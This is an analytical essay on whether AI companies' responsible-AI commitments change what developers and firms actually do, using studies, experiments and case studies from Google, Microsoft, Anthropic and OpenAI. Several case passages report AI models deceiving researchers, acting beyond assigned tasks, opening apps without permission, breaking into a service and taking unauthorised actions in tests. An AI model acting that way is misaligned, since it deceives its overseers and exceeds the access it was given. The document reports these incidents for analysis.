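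The review's two main findings are compatible, because a task can be routine and still have low priority. For example, developers may run a fairness test before every release and still ship the product on time when the result is bad. The review therefore supports the claim that programmes have established new procedures, but it gives little reason to think that those procedures usually take priority over deadlines.

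However, the figure of 120 counts papers that mention the problem, not companies that have it, and several papers may describe the same few large firms. Many of the interviewees also worked on responsible AI. People in most specialist departments think their work deserves more money and attention, so these interviewees might have complained even at a company that treated them fairly well.

### Why interviews show awareness better than conduct

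Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some combining methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two reported controlled experiments. An interview is a good way to learn whether someone has heard of an issue, because their answer shows it directly, but a much weaker way to learn what they did in the week before a launch.

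People's accounts of their own work may be incomplete or too favourable. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) first held pilot interviews with software engineering researchers about ethical decisions they had made at work. They concluded that participants might be unable to recall such decisions or uncomfortable discussing them face to face, so they used an online questionnaire instead. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, which interviewed 40 developers, found gaps between how they saw themselves and their actual work.

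Relying on volunteers also biases the evidence, because people who care about responsible AI are more likely to agree to talk about it for an hour. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the same bias affects many trials of responsible AI tools, which may therefore show only that a checklist helps people who already wanted one.

Researchers also often need the employer's consent to study a company from the inside. An employer can refuse access, choose which teams to show or forbid recordings, and employees may worry that a manager will recognise their words. The companies most confident in their programmes are probably the most willing to let researchers in. Relying on volunteers and employers' consent makes it hard to draw conclusions about the typical developer, though it does not always make the programmes look better, since people with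 a grievance may also volunteer.

Most papers in the review included participants from the United States, and only nine included participants from Asia. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that classify or predict, so the findings may not apply to generative AI. For example, a habit of testing loan models for group differences is weak evidence of how an engineer would treat a warning that a new model could help someone attack a computer network. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may create different pressures.

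Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company runs one of these programmes. All nine have also published studies that qualified for the review, and two of them, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, worked on both checklist studies. The review is unflattering to industry, so there is no obvious sign that these ties softened it. But much of this research comes from a small community whose members study similar companies and assess one another's work.

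### Developers who think the rules do not apply

Nahar and colleagues did an unusual study in which they watched developers who had no particular interest in responsible AI. They worked with a technology organisation that wanted to introduce responsible AI processes throughout its work. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a member of the governance team and a data scientist. They also held five formal interviews and two informal conversations. They observed about 22 hours in all.

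The governance team had written templates, broken the tasks into steps and prepared training, but developers mostly ignored them. One data scientist filling in a system design template completed only the section on data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. Another developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made her. One team did complete them, but after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

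Anyone who counted that team's completed templates would have recorded a success. The episode is a clear example of decoupling, though management had no plan to deceive anyone. The governance staff wanted the templates to work, but the developers saw them as paperwork for somebody else's problem.

The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers saw only meetings and working sessions, where people may talk less about ethics than they do elsewhere. The organisation did not allow recordings, so the account depends on notes. The observations date from 2023, when the programme was still being introduced, and a later visit might have found better habits. Even so, this evidence from developers supports what specialists say in interviews, that responsible AI work gets low priority. It also suggests that required reviews have an advantage over optional templates, though developers could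 just as easily respond to a requirement by filling in more forms afterwards.

### Freedom to criticise

A developer who notices a harm must also feel able to mention it. In a 2024 study, David Gray Widder and three colleagues called this freedom a "license to critique". They asked three corporate teams and one activist team to play a game that prompted a broad discussion of AI ethics. The players then compared the game with their teams' earlier discussions.

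Power within the group and ideas about what was in "scope" both affected whether people were willing to raise a criticism. Agreement that a meeting is about improving a product's accuracy can stop a developer from questioning whether the product should exist, even if nobody forbids the question. In Do-Ngoc and Carmel's summary of the study, teams distribute the freedom to criticise unevenly. That fits Ali and colleagues' finding that specialists run personal risks when they raise ethical issues.

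The study covered only four teams, so it can identify obstacles but not measure how common they are. Teams that fear their manager are also unlikely to volunteer for an ethics game, so the study probably missed the worst cases. Widder and colleagues doubted that such a game would change real products, because the situation it creates is hypothetical. Companies that use workshops and games to build a culture of open criticism should check whether people speak up afterwards, when doing so could delay a launch.

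### What experiments have shown

The best-known experiment on written codes of ethics and software developers, by McNamara and colleagues in 2018, is now mainly of historical interest. It took place before most responsible AI programmes had detailed rules, and it did not concern AI. It tested the code of ethics of a professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), rather than a company's own rules.

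The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer and read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems, such as how much user data to collect. For each problem, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code of ethics was central to the company's culture, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

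The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 problems. One problem resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only during official tests. Going by the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have built software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. Of these 105 professionals, 100 had said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for an organisation's success, so most of those who would have built the software had also endorsed ethics in general.

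The result does not prove that written codes have no effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. On a problem about the responsibility to report wrongdoing, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59% of the others, but the groups were too small to distinguish this difference reliably from chance. The experiment also recorded only what participants said they would do. Still, showing developers a code once, with no rule or reviewer to enforce it, probably does not change their decisions much.

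Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire, and none of them had chosen to build the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to build the software. The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so the students who followed the news may have been more careful to begin with. But the result suggests that a specific story about consequences might influence developers more than a list of principles.

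Nahar and colleagues tested a similar idea after their observations. They thought developers had become used to news stories about biased algorithms, which seemed unrelated to the developers' own products. So they used a language model to invent stories about harm that a developer's own system might cause, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, a system that schedules repairs keeps postponing maintenance on a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and a disabled employee gets trapped.

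The researchers compared these stories with ordinary machine-written ones in a study with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not advocates of responsible AI, a group other studies tend to miss. People who saw the surprising stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms and identified five times as many new categories of harm. However, the researchers measured attention during a research session, not whether any product changed. Nahar and colleagues note that games and nudges can lose their effect as the novelty wears off, and the stories may well become less engaging with repeated use.

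Other experimental work has also focused on what developers notice or feel. Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Elevating Developers' Accountability Awareness in AI Systems Development*, concluded that suitably tailored arguments can effectively influence how accountable developers feel. They distinguished accountability for following a process from accountability for its outcome. Feeling accountable may well lead to better conduct, but it is not itself a change in conduct. Deng and colleagues do not identify the two controlled experiments in their count. Together, the known experiments support the modest claim that a well-designed prompt can make developers think harder about harm for a while. They do not test a whole programme, with its required reviews, over the months in which supporters expect habits to form.

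### A study that could show an effect

A company could test whether a new pre-release review changes how developers work by introducing it to different teams at different times, in random order. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. Every team eventually gets the review, and the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it.

Suppose a company has 40 teams that build software for selecting people, such as job applicants or tenants. It could divide the teams randomly into four groups of ten. No group would have the review for the first three months. One group would then start it, and another would join every three months until all four had it. Throughout, outside evaluators would test each release on the same set of applications and record whether the gap between men and women exceeded a fixed limit. The teams must not see these applications, or they could adjust their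 products to pass the test.

Suppose 30% of releases exceed the limit in the first three months, in every group. In the next three months, the figure falls to 18% in the group with the review and to 26% in the groups still waiting. A simple comparison of before and after would credit the review with an improvement of 12 percentage points. But the waiting teams improved by 4 points without it, perhaps because of a news story or better tools. The estimated effect of the review is therefore:

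(30 − 18) − (30 − 26) = 8 percentage points.

Researchers would repeat the comparison each time another group started, and check that the combined result was larger than chance would produce.

This would show whether the review improved products, but not whether developers had changed. For that, the evaluators should test the version that each team first submits to its reviewers. If only the final versions become less biased, the reviewers are catching problems that developers still create. If the first versions improve too, developers have started to prevent the problems themselves. The company could also look at small projects exempt from the review. A team that begins to run fairness tests on those projects has probably come to see testing as part of good work, which is the change in culture that supporters predict. The company could also check the dates on the forms to find any team that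 filled them in after finishing the product.

The design has some practical difficulties. Developers talk to one another and change teams, so the waiting groups may pick up the new practice early, which would make the review look less effective than it is. Assigning whole divisions instead of teams would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare. Some teams might hurry a product out before their starting date, so researchers should track the timing of releases. They should also compare each new group only with teams still waiting, because groups that started earlier may still be improving, and comparing against them could hide a real benefit.

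The company should immediately review any product that could seriously hurt people and leave it out of the experiment, because delaying those reviews would be wrong. For less risky products, delay is often unavoidable, because a large company can rarely train all its teams in the same month. The number of reviews Microsoft handles each year suggests that a large developer would have enough releases to study. The researchers would need to publish their plan in advance and have a contractual right to report the results, because the company would otherwise be tempted to publish only favourable results.

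## Do the commitments change decisions when they are costly?

Until a company runs such an experiment, the most informative evidence comes from decisions in which keeping a commitment would have gone against the company's interests. A company that promises not to do something it never wanted to do will look the same from outside whether or not it takes the promise seriously. Microsoft's policy against social scoring, for example, has probably never lost it a sale.

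Suppose a company expects to gain G by doing something it has promised not to do. It expects to lose B through bad publicity, departing staff or legal trouble if it breaks the promise. If G is zero or less, the company would have held back without the promise. If G is above zero but smaller than B, the promise changes the decision. If G is larger than B, the company breaks its promise.

A company that wrote its own promise can rewrite it instead of breaking it, at a cost R. R is usually smaller than B, the cost of breaking the promise, because nobody can then say that the company broke its rules. A promise therefore changes a decision only while G, the gain from acting against it, is smaller than both B and R. If breaking a promise would cost $80 million and rewriting it would cost $20 million, a company offered a $50 million contract that conflicts with the promise will rewrite it and take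 the contract. Nobody can measure these amounts precisely, and some managers keep promises because they think they should. But the example shows why it matters how easily a company can rewrite its promises.

Costly cases can also make commitments look weaker than they are, because a firm rule stops people from proposing work that would break it. If Google's sales staff knew that weapons work was forbidden, they would not have brought such contracts to their managers, and there would have been no refusals to report.

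### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google's employees protested against its part in Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that Google did not renew the contract and published principles that included a list of things it would not build. TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) reports that the list covered weapons designed to hurt people and technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The list also covered technologies likely to cause overall harm.

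Giving up Maven was a real cost, but employees had pushed Google into it, and the pledge mostly recorded that decision. The pledge was also narrower than many people remember, since Google said in 2018 that it would continue to work with the armed forces in other areas.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. The Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with its users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google had replaced a commitment about outcomes with one about process, which it could keep while supplying a weapon, as long as it oversaw the project properly. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office complained of "vague language" in the blog post that accompanied the change.

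Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and the senior vice president James Manyika gave several reasons in that post. They wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, which is true but does not explain why Google dropped this promise in particular, since the objection to building weapons never depended on how advanced the technology was. They also wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025), and described a global competition for AI leadership, according to *Google scraps promise not to develop AI weapons*. These reasons are more relevant, because someone who thinks that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves could sincerely conclude that the 2018 pledge was a mistake.

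AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Google made the change a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Given the timing, Google may also have wanted to please the new administration, win defence contracts, or both.

The removal is some evidence that the pledge had restricted Google, because a company has little reason to delete a promise that does not limit what it does. The cost of keeping the pledge in 2025 is hard to estimate, since it would have consisted mostly of contracts that Google had not yet won. The pledge lasted nearly seven years and may have kept Google out of some work, but the company dropped it once its leaders wanted something else.

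### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. They were modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It expected its next set of requirements, ASL-3, to impose "difficult, binding constraints". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the text of version 2.1, still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

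Anthropic did keep part of this commitment at some expense. By 2025 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they would give little help to someone making a weapon. It could not show that the risk was high either, but in May it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the policy gave it an incentive to develop these safeguards and that the cost to its operations was reasonable. This is the company's own assessment, but the safeguards exist, and the policy had described them in advance.

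Anthropic also loosened some requirements as it came closer to having to meet them. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained models that needed ASL-3, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's reason was that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with a weapon would more likely find a way around the filters. That may be correct, but changing the standard in the month it first had to be met will attract suspicion.

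Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). The policy sets out two situations in which the company would still delay its work. In the first, Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic must at least match them. Neither applies in a close race where some competitors are careless, the situation that worries most people. Anthropic did keep an unconditional promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

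Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused, the least careful companies might set the pace. Semafor reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that a single company could not meet the hardest requirements, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

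Another reason is that a strict commitment can make a company less honest in testing its own models, because it bears the consequences of the result. GovAI explained that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

These arguments are reasonable, but they do not show that Anthropic had to change the text when it did. The old policy already had an escape clause. At first it covered only extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it covered any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise and used the clause later. GovAI answered that this would have tempted the company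 to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But GovAI also thought that a real pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, though it had always doubted that Anthropic would carry one out.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the revision to threats the US Department of Defense was making against the company. The threats probably did not start the revision, because Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had been pushing for it for about a year.

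No one has observed Anthropic refusing to pause when its policy required it. The policy affected the company's conduct while the cost of following it was moderate, but Anthropic expected that keeping its promise to pause would become too expensive, so it changed the promise in advance.

### Microsoft withdraws emotion recognition

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop selling tools on its Azure cloud platform that infer people's emotional state, age or gender from their faces. How reported in *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI* that new customers lost access that week and existing customers a year later. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had argued for years that such software could be biased, unreliable or invasive and that nobody should sell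 it.

The relevant commitment was the rule in Microsoft's 2022 Standard that a system must be fit for its purpose. But Microsoft published the Standard on the same day that it announced the withdrawal, after a two-year internal process, according to Fortune (2022). Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule led to the withdrawal or whether managers first decided to drop the tools and then wrote a rule that fitted the decision.

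Microsoft did not say how much revenue it gave up. It kept selling facial recognition, which companies such as Uber used to check that the right driver was behind the wheel. It required customers to apply for access and explain their intended use, but gave existing customers a year to do so. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* notes that Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition only from the Azure Face services. For other such systems, Microsoft promised only careful analysis, which the statement describes as much weaker. Microsoft also kept emotion recognition in Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people with impaired sight.

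The exception for blind users is easy to defend, and the withdrawal removed a product that people were using. The withdrawal also came well before the law required anything similar, as the European Union's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools took effect only in 2025.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store and analyse millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

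The commitment was clearly worded and predated the dispute. "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", Smith wrote, adding that Microsoft had insisted on this for more than two decades, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. The review found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reported that Microsoft concluded the customer had breached its terms of use.

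Microsoft acted because of journalists' reporting rather than its own checks, and employees and activists were also protesting, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at what their customers store, which protects privacy but makes this kind of misuse hard for them to find. The written principle still helped the critics, and it gave Smith grounds to act against a government customer.

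The decision probably cost Microsoft little money. According to the Guardian article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the calls out of the country within days of the first story, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft may have already lost much of the business before ending it. The decision risked a political quarrel and trouble with a valuable customer, but Microsoft kept most of the relationship. Amnesty International noted that it still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for military purposes. If the unit did move to Amazon, the surveillance may have continued with little interruption.

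### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The release had been due in October. People expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, however, it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

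Supporters of internal programmes can reasonably treat this as their best case, because it is the clearest example here of an internal check stopping a release. The company found a problem in its own tests when the product was nearly finished, and did not release it.

The cost was limited, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before, so it had other new products to sell. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had about the same results as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost its investment in one version and perhaps a month of sales of a better product.

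OpenAI's commercial interests supported the same decision as its safety standard. The behaviour that made the model unsafe would also have made it a bad product, since few businesses want an agent that lies about its work or opens applications without permission. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny because its models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

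Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

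This seems to be the most expensive decision. Anthropic risked its business with a very large customer and received an official label that could deter others. It could have avoided the dispute by accepting the government's terms.

The case also fits poorly with the view that companies behave well only when outsiders push them to. A government with the power to punish Anthropic pushed it to remove limits, and it refused. A critic can answer that Anthropic had a different audience in mind. An analysis from Fudan University treats the company's red lines on military use as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. A reputation for refusing such work might attract customers and researchers, but seeking it by defying the government would have been risky.

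Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when the Pentagon's threats were already news. The same leaders therefore kept one costly limit and gave up another at about the same time. One possible reason is that a pause could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers and the influence its leaders consider important for safety. Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not threaten either in the same way. The limits on use were also easier to apply, because Anthropic could tell what it was being asked to accept without relying on an uncertain test.

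### A delay that no promise required

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. The delay did not affect the models already on sale.

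Earlier pauses that year followed incidents. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the new delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety".

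Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the companies are that close, Anthropic lacked the clear lead that would have obliged it to wait under its own policy. The company had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it chose to wait until it could meet a stricter standard than the policy required.

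This complicates the criticism of the February revision. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed a major training run anyway. A commitment isn't necessary for a costly decision, and it doesn't guarantee one, since a company can abandon it when the cost is too high. But a voluntary delay depends on the judgement of the people who choose it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise also depends entirely on what its leaders believe.

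The six-week delay may do little to slow dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Other companies keep training in the meantime, and Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research. The estimate covers only time, not any benefit from making the next model better aligned or harder to steal. The delay may also have been expensive for Anthropic even if it had little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

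Anthropic had other possible reasons to delay. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, after raising $81 billion. A reputation for caution might reassure some new shareholders, though others would dislike seeing a competitor get ahead. Amodei also used the essay to call for mandatory testing and for laws that would slow the whole industry, and the delay made that request more credible.

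### What the cases have in common

| Decision | Commitment beforehand | Cost of keeping the commitment, or of the decision | What visibly set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its pledge, 2025 | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Future contracts of unknown value | Management, under a new administration |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | A halt of unknown length while rivals continue | Management, before any pause was due |
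| Microsoft withdraws emotion recognition, 2022 | A rule on fitness for purpose, published the same day | Sales of some face analysis tools | Internal review after years of criticism |
| Microsoft cuts off Unit 8200, 2025 | No technology for mass surveillance of civilians | Some services to one unit, and a political quarrel | Journalists and employees |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The company's standard for release | One model, and perhaps a month of sales | Internal tests |
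| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Limits on weapons and surveillance | Business with a very large customer, and an official sanction | The customer's demands |
| Anthropic delays training, 2026 | None that required it | At least six weeks in a close race | Management |

The companies mostly accepted a loss when they could roughly estimate it, as with one feature, one model or a few weeks. They rewrote their promises when the possible loss had no clear limit, as with a whole market or a pause that might last for years. The Pentagon case fits least well, because Anthropic could not have known how far the government would go. With only seven cases from four companies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

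Senior executives made or announced most of these decisions, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a responsible AI office can stop an ordinary product when no journalist or chief executive is paying attention. Microsoft's refusal to support facial recognition at traffic stops is better evidence because a working group made the decision, but it is a single example.

The list of broken promises is also biased towards clear ones, because a company never has to withdraw a promise as vague as "treat all people fairly". This makes Google and Anthropic look worse than companies that promised less, but it would be unfair to judge them more harshly for having made commitments specific enough to check.

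### The decisions nobody hears about

The public knows about only a small share of the decisions in which a commitment conflicted with profit. A company that turns down business because of a commitment may keep quiet about it, either to protect the customer's confidence or to avoid giving a competitor the idea. It has even more reason to keep quiet when it approves something that its principles seem to forbid.

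Publicly known cases can give a badly distorted picture of how often a company keeps its commitments. Suppose a company faces 100 decisions in which keeping a commitment would be costly, keeps the commitment in 30 of them and breaks it in 70. It announces 15 of the 30 because they make it look good, and journalists discover 7 of the 70. The public would then think that the company keeps its commitments about two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The error can also go the other way. If customers insist on secrecy and employees leak mainly the broken commitments, a company that usually keeps its commitments will look like one that usually breaks them.

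Without the Guardian's sources, Microsoft might have gone on supplying Unit 8200 without knowing what it stored. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra became public partly because people were expecting the model. If OpenAI had dropped a less advanced project at an earlier stage, probably nobody outside the company would have heard of it.

### Other reasons for the same decision

Companies would sometimes have made the same choice without a commitment. Microsoft might have dropped emotion recognition because it worked badly and attracted criticism. It might have cut off Unit 8200 to calm its employees, or because storing intercepted calls in the Netherlands could have caused trouble under European privacy law. OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to sell a deceptive model. Executives usually have several motives for a decision and may not know which one was decisive.

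The people affected benefit whatever the motive was, but the motive helps predict what the company will do next. If OpenAI shelved its model because of its safety standard, it would probably also shelve a dangerous model that is popular with customers. If it acted mainly because the model was unreliable, it may release the dangerous one.

The most informative cases are therefore those in which the commitment conflicted with money, law and public pressure all at once. None of the seven fully fits that description. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms comes closest, because a powerful customer was demanding the opposite and the penalty was severe, though the company could still expect some of its employees and customers to admire the decision. Its promise to pause could have been an even better test, but Anthropic rewrote the promise before a situation arose that would have required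 it to pause.

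## Can outsiders tell whether commitments are kept?

Outsiders need regular measurements to tell how a company handles the hundreds of ordinary cases its reviewers see each year, because a few famous decisions cannot show this. Researchers have published several large sets, but they mostly cover what companies say and how they organise themselves, and much less what developers do or whom the products hurt.

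### Disclosure, structure, conduct and harm

An outsider could measure four things. Disclosure is what a company publishes about its AI. Structure is its offices, rules and reviews. Conduct is what its people do when they build and release a product. Harm is the damage the product does to people outside the company.

For the tool that ranks job applicants, disclosure might be a model card stating that the team tested for differences between men and women. Structure would be a rule that requires the test and a reviewer who must approve the result. Conduct is whether the team fixed the gap it found or released the tool anyway. Harm is the number of qualified women who lost interviews because of the tool. A company can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. An accurate model card may describe a test whose results nobody acted on, and a diligent team may fix the gap between men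 and women but miss a worse one that affects disabled applicants.

Anyone can read a model card, and a company's reports usually describe its offices and rules. Outsiders need internal records or candid staff to measure conduct, and they have to follow the people a product affects to measure harm. AI has no public record comparable to the one of toxic releases that let researchers test the chemical industry's programme. Researchers who compare many companies therefore usually measure disclosure and structure. When they do ask about conduct, they mostly have to rely on the company's own description.

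### Scoring the White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House have had the most thorough public check. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who interviewed practitioners.)

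The eight commitments cover red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. The White House did not say what would count as keeping any of them, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to words in the original text. Scoring every company on each indicator produced 480 scores. The researchers used only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. Two researchers scored everything separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

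The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. One of the 11 was Palantir, which sells data analysis software. The researchers' detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks by default because it does not seem to develop frontier models, but this raises the average only to 23%.

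Default points matter more for the commitment on marking AI-generated content, where the average score was 92%. A company whose main models produce only text got all four points automatically. Cohere, for instance, scored 13 out of 30 (43%), but four of those points were for marking audio and images, which its models cannot make. On the other 26 indicators it scored 9 (35%).

### How one commitment becomes four indicators

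The seventh commitment is mainly about research on risks to society. In it, companies promise in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and manage AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues created an indicator for each of the first four promises but not for the last.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic | Adobe |
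|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowers trust and safety teams | A named team, with evidence that it has the resources or authority to deal with risks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Advances AI safety research | Research or tools for safeguards and safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advances privacy | Work on privacy risks from what models generate or from stored user data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protects children | Work with child protection groups, or tools that make abuse harder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
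| Score | | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The researchers had to use judgement in awarding each point. Adobe does research on fairness, but they did not count this as safety research. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it.

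The indicator on empowering teams is the most relevant to the view that a programme depends on how much power its staff have. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot maker, got the point. Google got it on evidence that its trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a launch. The scorers noted Microsoft's Responsible AI Council but found no evidence that the company had empowered its trust and safety team. "Trust and safety" often means the staff who deal with abuse by users, so Microsoft may have lost the point partly because it uses a different name for the work.

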